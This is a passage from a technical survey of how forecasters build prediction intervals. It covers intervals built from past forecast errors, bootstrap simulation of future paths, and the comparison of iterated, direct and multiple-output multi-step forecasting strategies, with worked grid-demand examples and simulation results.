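Suppose the grid operator does this for 300 past midnights. For 6 p.m., the 15th smallest of the 300 errors is $-1.5$ gigawatts and the 15th largest is $+2.6$. If tonight's forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow is 31 gigawatts, the interval runs from 29.5 to 33.6. The operator gets the interval for 1 a.m. from the 300 errors for that hour, which will probably be much smaller.

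This method assumes neither a formula for error growth nor normally distributed errors. The interval in the example extends further above the forecast than below it because demand has far exceeded the forecast more often than it has fallen far short. Williams and Goodman saw something similar in monthly counts of business telephone lines, where the errors resembled a skewed gamma distribution more than a normal one.

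The past forecast errors also reflect most of the problems on Chatfield's list. If the model was wrong or its coefficients were inaccurate, the past errors were larger, which makes the interval wider. Gardner also measured his residuals at each horizon, but they reflect these problems less well because his model was fitted to data that included the outcomes.

Hardly anyone used the method for years. Gardner called it so tedious that nobody seemed to have applied it since 1971, and Chatfield blamed the computers of the time. Refitting a model 300 times now takes little computation for the models these authors had in mind, but it can still take a lot for a large machine-learning model.

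### When past errors are a fair guide

Lee and Scholtes showed that these intervals have the right coverage in large samples if the series is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that one long record is enough to learn how it behaves. The forecast errors must also have a smooth distribution around the two quantiles. The model need not be right, and can be any rule that turns a fixed number of recent observations into a forecast, or even an expert's judgement.

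The number of observations used for fitting should stay fixed, but in Williams and Goodman's procedure it grows by one at each origin. The early errors therefore come from models fitted to much less data than today's model, and they are not a sample of the errors that today's model will make. Lee and Scholtes instead keep the window at a constant length, dropping the oldest observation whenever they add a new one.

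Their method also corrects the interval for a consistent bias. If a model always forecasts one unit too low, the errors centre on $+1$ and both quantiles move up by one. The interval is then in the right place, although the point forecast is still one unit too low.

To see how much of this holds in small samples, they simulated series of 120 observations and used windows of 30, which left 90 past errors at one step and 81 at ten. They built 80% intervals from these errors and from the standard formula, then simulated 1,000 possible continuations of each series and counted how many fell inside. They repeated this 1,000 times for each set-up. The table gives the average coverage, which should be 80%, for five of the set-ups, all with normal shocks.

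| True process | Forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 1 step | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, $\phi=0.85$ | Autoregression | 79% | 74% | 78% | 73% |
| Autoregression, $\phi=0.85$ | Autoregression, forecasts shifted by 1 | 59% | 69% | 78% | 74% |
| Autoregression, $\phi=0.85$ | Random walk | 80% | 92% | 78% | 76% |
| Autoregression with a moving-average term | Exponential smoothing | 79% | 89% | 79% | 78% |
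| Random walk | Autoregression | 78% | 67% | 78% | 71% |

When the model is right, using past errors has no advantage, and both methods' coverage is about six points too low at ten steps. When the model is wrong, the formula's intervals can be too narrow or too wide, and their coverage at ten steps ranges from 67% to 92%. With past errors the range is 71% to 78%. The last row is a random walk, which breaks the stationarity condition, and past errors do worst there. Lee and Scholtes advise differencing or removing seasonal patterns first.

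They also tried shocks that were not normal. With strongly skewed exponential shocks and the correct autoregression, the formula's 80% interval covered 89% of outcomes one step ahead, and the past-error interval covered 78%.

The coverage of intervals built from past errors drops as the horizon grows, even in the favourable cases. This is probably partly because neighbouring errors overlap, so the 81 ten-step errors cover only nine separate stretches of ten steps. The intervals therefore vary a lot from one series to the next. The standard errors that Lee and Scholtes report for the first row imply that the ten-step coverage of an individual interval has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points with past errors and about 7 with the formula. Someone forecasting a single series wouldn't know whether their interval had, for example, 55% or 90% coverage.

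### How long a record the method needs

Lee and Scholtes conclude that a forecaster generally needs at least 120 observations for horizons up to ten steps. With that many, windows of 20 to 30 observations worked well. A longer window improves each forecast but leaves fewer errors for estimating the quantiles.

This requirement is demanding for business data, since it means ten years of observations for a monthly series. In Gardner's subset of the M-competition, the average number of fitted observations was 20 for annual series, 38 for quarterly and 68 for monthly. So the method would have been hard to apply to most of the series that showed the need for it.

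The 120 figure is also for 80% intervals ten steps ahead, and higher coverage needs more data. Each limit of a 95% interval has 2.5% of the errors beyond it, or about two out of 81. Lee and Scholtes report that the advantage over the formula was somewhat smaller at 95%. Intervals with 95% coverage 24 steps ahead probably need several times as much data.

### Real exchange rates

Economists have argued for decades about whether real exchange rates, which adjust for differences in price levels, return to a long-run average or follow a random walk. A forecaster can therefore defend either model, but the two imply prediction intervals of very different widths at long horizons. Lee and Scholtes used monthly rates between the US dollar and nine other currencies. They used 120 months of data to build intervals for each of the next ten months, then moved forward a month and repeated this until the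 data ran out.

The coverage of intervals from the formula depended heavily on the model and varied from country to country, but the coverage of intervals based on past errors changed little between the two models.

They also used Christoffersen's test to check whether the one-step intervals had the right coverage given recent events. The test is based on the number of misses and whether misses follow one another. For Canada, the 95% intervals from past errors covered 91% of outcomes, against 89% for the formula, and the test rejected both. It also rejected the past-error intervals in a few other cases.

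Intervals built from past errors at each horizon have the same width whatever is happening at the forecast origin, because their quantiles come from the whole record. Their coverage is therefore only marginal, meaning that it holds on average rather than under particular conditions. Lee and Scholtes consider this the method's main limitation. More recent conformal methods use the same errors but adjust the width as outcomes arrive.

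### The later M competitions

Entrants in the third M competition, M3, didn't supply intervals for its 3,003 series. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023), which proposes a new forecasting method, later scored intervals on the M3 series for several standard methods. The intervals from automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA were again too narrow. Simulating future paths from those fitted models instead of using their formulas made the intervals narrower still. The new method's intervals scored better but also tended to be too narrow.

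A crude way to widen intervals is to combine methods. Free Range Stats' *Forecast Combination* (2016) describes a function that averages the point forecasts of two models and takes the outermost limits of their intervals. The result covers at least as many outcomes as either interval alone. But if both models make the same mistake, such as missing a change in trend, the combined interval will probably miss the outcome too.

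M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, was the first of the M competitions to score prediction intervals, with a target coverage of 95%. According to the organisers' page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, they ranked entries by the interval score, scaled so that it could be averaged across series in different units. They also published the absolute difference between each entry's coverage and 95%, which doesn't show whether coverage was too low or too high, since 92% and 98% give the same value.

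Coverage averaged over all horizons can also hide problems. Gardner's Chebyshev intervals contained 96.4% of outcomes overall, close to the 95% target. But they were too wide at the first step, where they contained 98.6%, and slightly too narrow at the sixth, where they contained 93.3%.

Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Victor Richmond Jose examined the calibration and precision of 20 sets of M4 intervals at different horizons. Packt's *Conformal prediction for time series and forecasting* presents their study as evidence that reliable intervals were still hard to produce nearly half a century after Williams and Goodman. However, *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' account of the results, reports that the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also specified their 95% intervals very well. Both entries had learned from many thousands of series at once, which a forecaster with only one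 short series cannot do.

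## Resampling residuals along simulated future paths (from 1985)

Collecting past errors at long horizons takes a long record, but even a short record gives almost as many one-step residuals as observations. The residual bootstrap uses these residuals to build intervals for every horizon. It simulates the future many times with the fitted model, using randomly drawn residuals as the future shocks. Robert Stine published bootstrap prediction intervals for regression in 1985 and applied the idea to autoregressions in 1987.

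### Simulating the next few hours

The simplest version fits the model only once. tsbootstrap's *Forward forecast intervals*, a tutorial for a Python package, describes a procedure that comes down to this for a 90% interval:

1. Fit an autoregression to the record and keep its coefficients and residuals.
2. Subtract the average residual from each residual, so that the pool has mean zero.
3. Start from the last observed values and run the model $H$ steps forward, adding a residual drawn with replacement from the pool at every step.
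4. Repeat step 3 about 1,000 times.
5. At each horizon, sort the simulated values and take the one with 5% of them below it and the one with 5% above it.

Suppose the grid operator's fitted model is $\hat y_{t+1}=0.9\,y_t$, demand at midnight was 2.0 above normal, and the pool holds five residuals: −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. (A real pool would be much larger.) Three simulated nights might look like this:

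| Residuals drawn | 1 a.m. | 2 a.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.3, 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.41 | 2.07 |
| 0.8, 0.8, −0.1 | 2.60 | 3.14 | 2.73 |
| −0.5, −0.1, −0.3 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 0.66 |

The 1 a.m. values lie between 1.3 and 2.6, since each is 1.8 plus one residual. The 2 a.m. values can lie anywhere from 0.67 to 3.14, because each path carries nine tenths of its first residual into the second hour and then adds another. The simulated value for 3 a.m. is the point forecast plus the third draw, 0.9 times the second and 0.81 times the first. This is the Box–Jenkins error sum with residuals in place of future shocks, so the simulated values spread out in line with the variance formula without anyone having to work out the weights.

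The interval for 1 a.m. extends further above 1.8 than below it because the largest residual is 0.8 and the smallest is −0.5. The procedure does not assume that errors follow a bell curve.

The tutorial includes two checks on simulated data from a stationary autoregression. In the first, the width of the 90% interval grows from 3.29 at the first step to 3.67 at the twentieth, close to the maximum of about 3.74 implied by the true coefficients. In the second, 80% intervals fitted to 400 observations cover 78.6% of new simulated outcomes on average over eight steps. These conditions are easy because the record is long and the fitted model has the right form.

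### Refitting the model on artificial histories

The simple version treats the fitted coefficients as exact, so it leaves out the part of the forecast error that comes from estimating them. When the operator estimated $\phi$ as 0.9 instead of the true 0.8, that part was 0.2 one hour ahead, and it reaches 0.53 five hours ahead. (If demand is exactly normal at midnight, both values of $\phi$ give the same forecast, so this part of the error depends on where the series is.)

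To include this part, the forecaster needs to know how much the estimates would vary from one history to another. The bootstrap approximates this variation by running the fitted model with resampled residuals to produce an artificial record as long as the real one. Refitting the model to that record gives slightly different coefficients. A thousand artificial records give a thousand sets of coefficients, and each set produces one simulated future.

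An artificial record that starts in the past and runs forward could end at any level, but tonight's forecast has to start from tonight's demand, 2.0 above normal. Lori Thombs and William Schucany solved this problem in 1990 by generating the records backwards. In a stationary linear autoregression, the correlation between neighbouring hours is the same in both directions, so a model can also express each hour's demand as a fraction of the next hour's plus noise. Starting from the observed midnight value and working back hour by hour gives an artificial record that always ends where the real one does.

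The backward trick takes a lot of computing time and has statistical problems. McCullough (1994), in *Bootstrapping forecast intervals*, points out that the residuals of the backward model typically aren't independent draws from one distribution, which makes them unsuitable for ordinary resampling. Some models have no backward version, including the GARCH models that economists use for volatility, in which the size of today's shock depends on the size of earlier ones.

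Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, noticed that the backward step was unnecessary. An artificial record serves only to show how much the coefficients vary, and it can do that wherever it ends. Only the simulated future has to start from the observed values. Their procedure is:

1. Compute the residuals, centre them, and scale them up slightly. The factor, which Stine suggested, is $\sqrt{(T-p)/(T-2p)}$ for $T$ observations and $p$ lags, or 1.047 with 25 observations and two lags.
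2. Generate an artificial record forwards and refit the model to it.
3. Go back to the last $p$ real observations and simulate one future from them, using the refitted coefficients and newly drawn residuals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (1,000 in their experiments) and read off the quantiles at each horizon.

They also argue against holding the end of the record fixed while refitting. When the coefficients are known, the last $p$ values contain everything relevant to the forecast, but estimated coefficients depend on the whole record, so fixing the last $p$ values is not the same as fixing all the data. Letting the artificial records end at any values may also make the refitted coefficients less variable, which could explain why their intervals did slightly better than the backward ones in some cases.

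(Accounts of Stine's own method differ. Pascual and colleagues list him among those whose intervals include parameter uncertainty, but centre them on the usual point forecast. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero (2025), in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, write that his 1987 proposal leaves it out. Lee and Scholtes cite his 1985 work as a way to deal with parameter uncertainty, which fits better with the older account.)

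### How much the refitting helps

Pascual and colleagues tested the methods on a second-order autoregression with coefficients 1.75 and −0.76 and normal shocks. They built 80% intervals for three steps ahead from each of 1,000 simulated series. With 25 observations, the normal formula's intervals covered 70.0% of outcomes, the backward bootstrap's 70.1% and their own method's 73.3%. With 100 observations, all three covered about 78%. So refitting closed about a third of the gap to 80% with 25 observations and made little difference with 100. Coverage also varied a lot between series, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points for their own intervals at 25 observations.

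The bootstrap has a bigger advantage when shocks are skewed. For a moving-average series with exponential shocks, 100 observations and a horizon of three steps, the formula's 80% intervals covered 85% of outcomes, missing 4% on the low side and 10.5% on the high side. The bootstrap intervals covered 79.6%, with misses of about 10% on each side. More data doesn't fix the formula's imbalance, because the formula assumes a symmetric bell curve.

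In a refitted model the residuals are still a little too small, and Stine's scaling is only a rough correction. Dimitris Politis and his colleagues replace these residuals with predictive residuals. For each time $t$, they fit the model without the row of data in which $y_t$ is the outcome, predict $y_t$, and record the error. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 is 4, so the residual of 9 is 5. Without the 9, the mean is 2.75 and the error is 6.25, a quarter larger. Least-squares regression doesn't require refitting, because the predictive residual equals the ordinary one divided by one minus the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the observation pulls the fit towards itself. The difference between the two kinds of residual vanishes as the series gets longer.

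A predictive residual corrects only for the model having fitted $y_t$ as an outcome. It is not quite an out-of-sample forecast error, because $y_t$ still appears as an input in the row for $t+1$, and observations later than $t$ still help to set the coefficients.

Pan and Politis (2016), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions*, combine these residuals with a different way of using the refitted model. They simulate the future with the original coefficients, forecast it with the refitted ones, and collect the differences, rather than taking quantiles of futures simulated with the refitted coefficients. Adding quantiles of these differences to the real forecast gives the interval. The original fit stands in for the unknown true model, and the refitted model for the forecaster's estimate. Politis calls an interval "pertinent" if the simulation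 reproduces the estimation error and the future shock separately, as well as their sum.

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero compared these methods on a first-order autoregression with $\phi=0.6$ and normal shocks, using 500 simulated series for each sample size. The target was 95% coverage three steps ahead, where an interval calculated from the true model is 4.78 wide.

| Method | Coverage, 25 observations | Coverage, 50 observations | Average width, 25 observations |
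|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 89.0% | 92.1% | 4.35 |
| Simulated paths, no refitting | 88.7% | 92.0% | 4.39 |
| Refitting on backward records | 89.7% | 92.3% | 4.51 |
| Refitting on forward records | 90.1% | 92.5% | 4.57 |
| Refitting, predictive residuals and differences | 92.0% | 93.5% | 5.03 |
| Refitting with random weights | 93.2% | 94.1% | 5.52 |

With 25 observations, forward refitting adds about 1.5 percentage points to the coverage of the plain simulated paths, and Pan and Politis's version adds nearly two more. The table doesn't show the effects of the predictive residuals and of collecting differences separately.

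The last row is one of Novo and Sánchez-Sellero's own methods. It gives each observation a random weight with mean 1 and refits the model to the weighted data, minimising absolute rather than squared errors. It generates no artificial records and is faster. Three steps ahead, this method and another of theirs had the coverage closest to the target. One step ahead, the Pan and Politis intervals did at least as well.

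The best intervals in the table are wider than the true model's. They have to be, because limits estimated from 25 observations are sometimes in the wrong place, and the extra width makes up for this on average. Coverage can still be too low for a particular series. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, proved that in a linear model a residual-bootstrap interval has about a 50% chance of covering less than its nominal level, given the data the forecaster has. They propose an algorithm that also controls this chance. In Novo and Sánchez-Sellero's experiment with 25 observations, forward refitting gave an interval with at least 95% coverage for only 28% of the series, and Pan and Politis's version did so for 40%.

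### Nonlinear models, where iterating the forecast goes wrong

Feeding a linear model its own predictions gives the best forecast at every horizon, but this fails for nonlinear models, even if the forecaster knows the model exactly.

Wu and Politis (2024), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Nonlinear Autoregressive Models*, use this example, where the shocks are normal with variance 1:

$$X_t=0.2+\log\left(0.5+|X_{t-1}|\right)+\varepsilon_t .$$

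If the latest value is 0.32, the forecast for the next step is zero, to two decimals. Putting zero back into the formula gives an iterated forecast of $0.2+\log 0.5\approx-0.49$ for the step after, which is the lowest value the function can take. But the next value will be zero plus a shock, and a shock in either direction raises the expected value of the step after. Averaged over the shocks, the expected value two steps ahead is about 0.36.

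Simulated paths solve this problem because each path's shocks pass through the curve before the paths are averaged. At each horizon, the mean of the simulated values minimizes expected squared error, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. Wu and Politis recommend the median for data such as financial returns, whose extreme values can make squared errors meaningless.

Over 5,000 simulated series of 400 observations, the iterated forecast and the mean of the simulated paths both had a mean squared error of 0.96 one step ahead. Two steps ahead, the error was 1.38 for the iterated forecast and 1.24 for the mean of the simulated paths. Five steps ahead, it was 1.61 and 1.22, respectively. Giving the iterated forecast the true coefficients didn't help (1.63 at five steps).

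Their intervals use refitting and predictive residuals, as for linear models. The hardest of their seven test models was $X_t=\log(10+5e^{0.9X_{t-1}})+\varepsilon_t$. With 50 observations and a 95% target, simulated paths without refitting covered 90.6% of outcomes one step ahead and 85.3% five steps ahead. Adding both refitting and predictive residuals raised coverage to 94.1% and 90.4%. With 400 observations, both versions were within about one percentage point of the target at five steps.

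Refitting can also go wrong on short records. In a model that switches between two regimes, each regime gets only part of the data, and some refitted models are nearly explosive. With 50 observations, one set of refitted intervals had an average width of 9.0 at five steps ahead, compared with 5.65 for the true model's intervals. Wu and Politis reran the simulations that produced abnormally large or small predictions, so their averages leave out the worst of these failures.

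These methods assume that the form of the curve is known. Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, drop that assumption. They estimate the next value as a weighted average of what followed similar values in the past. They estimate the size of the shocks in the same way, so the simulated paths can spread out more from some starting points than from others. This requires choosing a window, which sets how close past values must be to count as similar. A wide window flattens the peaks and troughs of the curve, and this bias distorts forecasts several steps ahead. Politis and Wu found that a window narrower than the usual one makes the bias negligible and so gives notably better intervals at longer horizons.

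The latest work, Wu's *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026), replaces the curve with a standard fully connected network trained to minimise squared error. The main difficulty was to show that the artificial records a trained network generates behave like the real series. Wu proves that, as the data grow, the records' long-run distribution approaches that of the real series and their dependence also fades with time. Without that result, the variation among networks retrained on artificial records could not be used to estimate the error of the original network. In Wu's simulations, the networks performed better than kernel smoothing as the number of inputs grew.

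The theory covers networks with fewer parameters than the record has observations, which excludes many networks people use in practice. Intervals that include estimation error also require retraining the network for every artificial record.

### When the simulated paths mislead

Every version described here assumes that the model has the right form and that the shocks are independent draws from one distribution. In the versions with a changing spread, the second assumption applies to the shocks divided by their spread. Refitting doesn't protect against a wrong form, since each artificial record comes from the same wrong model. Lee and Scholtes note that when the form is wrong, these intervals are invalid and tend to be too narrow, however long the record.

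For example, in one series each hour's demand is 1.2 times the previous hour's minus 0.4 times the one before, plus a normal shock. In another, it is 0.6 times the previous hour's plus 0.3 times the one before, plus a normal shock. The correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.857 in both, so an operator who fits a model with only one lag will get a coefficient of about 0.857 for either series. With plenty of data, the model's 90% intervals have the correct coverage one hour ahead for both series, but three hours ahead they cover about 83% of outcomes in the first and 94% in the second.

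The one-lag model's residuals are the right size in both cases, but they aren't independent. Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.34 in the first series, so real errors accumulate more than independent draws do. In the second series the correlation is −0.26, so real errors partly cancel. An operator who checked the residuals for autocorrelation would have noticed either problem and could have added a lag.

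In practice, forecasters have to choose the number of lags, but most early simulations treated it as known. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive models of unknown or infinite lag order* (2002) criticizes this assumption because the number is usually unknown and may be infinite. The coverage figures in this literature are therefore probably better than a forecaster would get after choosing the model from the same short record.

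Outliers cause the opposite problem, intervals that are too wide. If a faulty meter adds 5 gigawatts to a single reading, a model with $\phi=0.9$ has a residual about 5 gigawatts too high in that hour and another about 4.5 too low in the next, when the reading returns to normal. Both go into the pool, and the simulated paths draw them repeatedly. A real surge that fades at the rate the model predicts leaves only one large residual. In simulations with isolated outliers like the meter error, *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020) found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were too wide and generally covered at least 98% of outcomes. Its proposed robust method gave significantly narrower intervals.

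## When the model is learned: iterating one model or fitting one for each horizon

Forecasters have to learn a model's form and coefficients from the data, and mistakes in either add to the error from noise, which accumulates even under a perfect model. Iterating one model compounds these mistakes because each forecast is fed back in as an input. Fitting a separate model for each horizon avoids this feedback but uses a short record less efficiently.

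### A small mistake, iterated ten times

Suppose hourly demand follows the first-order autoregression with $\phi=0.9$ and shocks of standard deviation 1, and the operator estimates the coefficient as 0.95. An error of that size is typical with about 75 observations, because the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05. Demand at midnight is 2.0 above normal. The iterated forecast for 10 a.m. is $0.95^{10}\times2.0\approx1.20$, and the best possible forecast is $0.9^{10}\times2.0\approx0.70$. The operator's forecast is therefore 0.50 too high on average at 10 a.m., compared with 0.10 too high at 1 a.m.

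The noise at ten hours has a standard deviation of 2.15, so it still dominates. Averaging over many origins shows how much each source adds to the mean squared error:

| Horizon | From noise | From the wrong coefficient | Coefficient's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.05 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 0.18 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.62 | 0.33 | 6.6% |
| 24 | 5.23 | 0.24 | 4.3% |

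As the horizon grows from one hour to ten, the noise variance grows 4.6-fold and the contribution from the error in the coefficient grows 25-fold. That contribution shrinks after about 13 hours, because the forecasts made with the right and wrong coefficients both return to the long-run mean.

The same mistake distorts the width of the interval more. The standard formula with a coefficient of 0.95 gives a ten-hour standard deviation of 2.58, but the typical error is 2.23, so a nominal 90% interval covers 94% of outcomes. If the operator had estimated 0.85 instead, the interval would have been too narrow and covered 84%. In both cases the one-hour interval covers 90%.

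### How errors pass through a nonlinear model

For a nonlinear model the multiplier changes from step to step. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted one-step model, $\hat y_{t+h}$ the iterated forecast and $e_h=y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h}$ its error. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(y_{t+h})$ splits the next error in two:

$$e_{h+1}=\big[y_{t+h+1}-\hat f(y_{t+h})\big]+\big[\hat f(y_{t+h})-\hat f(\hat y_{t+h})\big].$$

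The first bracket is the error the model would make when forecasting one step ahead from the true value, which includes both the new shock and the inaccuracy of $\hat f$. The second bracket is the effect of starting from a forecast instead, and is roughly the previous error $e_h$ times the slope of $\hat f$. A slope of 1.2 therefore increases old errors by a fifth at every step, and a slope of 0.5 halves them.

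Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, turn this recursion into a bound. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the model can magnify a difference between two inputs (its Lipschitz constant). Then $|e_{h+1}|$ is at most $L|e_h|$ plus the size of the new one-step error. If none of the one-step errors over $k$ steps exceeds $\hat q$, repeated substitution gives

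$$|e_k|\le\hat q\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})=\hat q\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}\qquad(L\neq1),$$

and $|e_k|\le k\hat q$ when $L=1$. When $L$ is below 1, the bound levels off at $\hat q/(1-L)$.

They take $\hat q$ from a conformal quantile of one-step errors, so each new one-step error exceeds $\hat q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The probability that at least one of $k$ errors exceeds $\hat q$ is at most $k\alpha$, so the bounds for all $k$ steps hold together with probability at least $1-k\alpha$.

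With $\alpha=0.1$ and ten steps, that guarantee's lower bound on the probability is already zero. To guarantee 90% over ten hours, the operator needs $\alpha=0.01$, which makes $\hat q$ about 2.6. With the fitted coefficient of 0.95 as $L$, the factor is 8.0 and the interval is the forecast plus or minus 21. An ordinary 90% interval for the tenth hour needs only about 3.7 on each side. Some of the extra width comes from covering all ten hours at once, but most comes from allowing for ten errors of the maximum size in the same direction, whereas real shocks partly cancel.

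The bound can also be useless for a model whose forecast errors stay small. If the true model is $0.9y$ and the fitted one is $0.9y+0.05\sin(40y)$, no one-step prediction is off by more than 0.05, and no ten-step iterated forecast by more than 0.33. But the fitted model's slope reaches 2.9, which makes the ten-step factor more than 22,000. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues suggest, as future work, replacing the single worst-case $L$ with local values.

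In a test on a simulated rotating system with forecasts up to five steps ahead, intervals with the one-step width quickly lost coverage as the horizon grew. Coverage of their widened intervals stayed above the guaranteed level, and these intervals were much narrower than ones calibrated on the worst error along each path. The guarantee requires independent starting points from the system's long-run distribution, the "invariant measure" of the title. A simulator can produce these approximately, but someone with one historical record of demand has only a single dependent sequence.

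### Why a good one-step fit is not enough

Choosing the model with the smallest one-step error does not reliably avoid these problems. In the autoregression, the wrong coefficient raised the one-step mean squared error by only 1.3%, which is too small a difference to detect in 75 observations. The one-step error also measures only the first bracket of the recursion, and two models can fit the past equally well but have very different slopes.

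The model's inputs also differ between training, when it predicts each value from real past values (called teacher forcing), and iterated forecasting, when it uses its own predictions. Real demand is jagged because every hour brings a shock, but iterated forecasts contain no shocks and soon form a smooth curve. A neural network or a set of decision trees may not have been trained on inputs that smooth, and its errors on real inputs are then a poor guide to how it will behave on smooth ones.

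*Kairos* (2025) introduces a forecasting model that produces 128 values at a time, and compares feeding the model its own forecasts with feeding it the true values. On a standard set of electricity transformer data, the model forecast five rounds in a row. From the second round on, its mean absolute error was 10% to 15% higher when it was fed its own forecasts. The gap didn't rise steadily from round to round. It overstates the error caused by feedback, because the true values also contain information that no forecaster could have had at the forecast origin.

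One remedy is to change the training. *Forecasting* describes variants of the iterated strategy that choose the one-step model's coefficients to minimise the error of the iterated forecast at step $h$. *AROpt* (2026) proposes a related method for neural networks, which changes how much weight training gives to the errors at each stage of the iteration. Both still iterate a single model, whereas the direct strategy does not iterate.

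### Bias against variance

The usual argument is that iterated forecasts have more bias and direct forecasts have more variance. Two examples show the size of each effect.

The two-lag series from the previous section, with coefficients 0.6 and 0.3, illustrates the bias. A model with only one lag has a one-hour coefficient of 0.857, which becomes 0.21 when iterated ten times. The best one-lag coefficient for ten hours ahead is 0.43, which a direct regression finds given enough data. The iterated forecast's mean squared error at ten hours is about 6% larger than the direct forecast's. More data will not remove this difference, but adding the second lag to the one-hour model would.

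In the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$, one lag is correct, so both strategies are now unbiased in large samples and differ in variance. The direct ten-hour regression estimates its coefficient from outcomes that contain ten hours of noise. Standard large-sample formulas show that the part of the mean squared error due to estimation is 15 times its one-hour value for the iterated forecast and 31 times for the direct one. With 200 observations, estimation adds 1.6% to the iterated forecast's mean squared error and 3.4% to the direct forecast's. With 50 observations, it adds about 6% and 14%.

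So it is better to iterate one model when the record is short and the lags are roughly right, and to fit a separate model for each horizon when the record is long and the one-step model is badly wrong. In these examples, the choice changes forecast error by only a few percent.

Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, dispute the claim that iteration is inherently more biased. For a linear model with two lags, they prove that iterating a suitable one-step model can exactly reproduce any direct two-step model. But the usual one-step training generally won't find that model. In the one-lag example, a coefficient of 0.902 would give the best two-hour forecast, but one-step training gives 0.857. Their result therefore supports training on multi-step errors more than it supports ordinary iteration.

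The case for iterating is stronger with nonlinear models. Iterating a small nonlinear formula produces a more complicated one. For example, a one-step model with a term for the product of the last two values has squared terms after two steps, which a direct model of the same size lacks. Green and colleagues tested this with very small neural networks on transformer data, forecasting two steps ahead. The iterated networks had lower average error than the direct ones, but their error varied more between training runs, the reverse of the textbook pattern. However, the networks were deliberately limited to two hidden units, and a two-step test shows little about forecasts a day ahead.

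They also found that iteration tends to do better when most of the noise is real change in the process, and direct forecasting when most of it is measurement error. Measurement error biases the one-step coefficients, and iteration compounds the bias.

### 170 economic series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested the two strategies on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, re-estimating the autoregressions every month on the data available at the time. The table gives the ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's, averaged over series. A value above 1 means that iterating was more accurate on average.

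| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series), 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35 series), 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All other series (135), 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All other series (135), 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasting has a clear advantage only for prices, wages and money, and only when the model uses four lags. These series have long memory, so a four-lag model leaves out lags that matter, and iterating it compounds the error. With 12 lags the advantage disappears.

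For everything else, iterating is slightly better, and more so at longer horizons. Theoretical work at the time, however, tended to recommend direct forecasts because low-order autoregressions are rarely correct. At 24 months, the variance of the direct forecasts outweighed their robustness. Consistent with this, direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half of the evaluation period, when there was more data to estimate from.

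Results for some series were far from the average. With four lags and a 24-month horizon, the direct forecast's mean squared error was at least 23% higher than the iterated forecast's for a tenth of the 170 series, and at least 15% lower for another tenth. Marcellino and colleagues found that iterating a model worked best on average when the Akaike criterion was used to choose the number of lags.

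Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, but direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

### Forecasting a whole block at once

A machine-learning model with many outputs offers a third choice. It can forecast all 24 hours in one pass, without feeding its forecasts back in as inputs or fitting 24 separate models. Ben Taieb and colleagues compared this multiple-output strategy with the iterated and direct ones on the 111 series of the NN5 forecasting competition. Each series records daily cash machine withdrawals over 735 days, and the task was to forecast the next 56 days.

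The learning method was a form of nearest neighbours, which finds past stretches that resemble the most recent days and averages what followed them. The direct strategy searches separately for the best number of neighbours for each of the 56 days. The multiple-output strategy uses one set of neighbours for the entire 56-day sequence, so the forecast keeps more of the day-to-day pattern of real data.

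After removing seasonal patterns and averaging models with different numbers of neighbours, the average percentage error over the final 56 days was 21.7% for direct forecasts, 21.4% for iterated ones and 20.2% to 20.3% for multiple-output ones. Forecasting in several blocks, with a separate model for each, did about as well as forecasting all the days at once. Multiple-output strategies were best in every configuration tested. Iterated forecasts usually beat direct ones, though often not by a statistically significant margin. A hybrid that fitted a new model for each day and gave it the earlier forecasts as inputs had errors of around 40% when the seasonal pattern was left in.

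That result came from one learning method on one kind of data. *Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) covered 18 datasets and five kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks, at horizons from 10 to 80 steps. No established strategy was significantly better than the others at the 95% confidence level. The best results came from new combinations, in which one model forecasts the horizon in two large blocks and a second model corrects the first one's errors. The best new combination beat the best established strategy in over 84% of 1,080 experiments, but that figure overstates the new strategies' advantage because there were many more of them to pick the best from. Ranks across datasets are better evidence, and by rank the leading combinations were significantly better than at least half of the established strategies.

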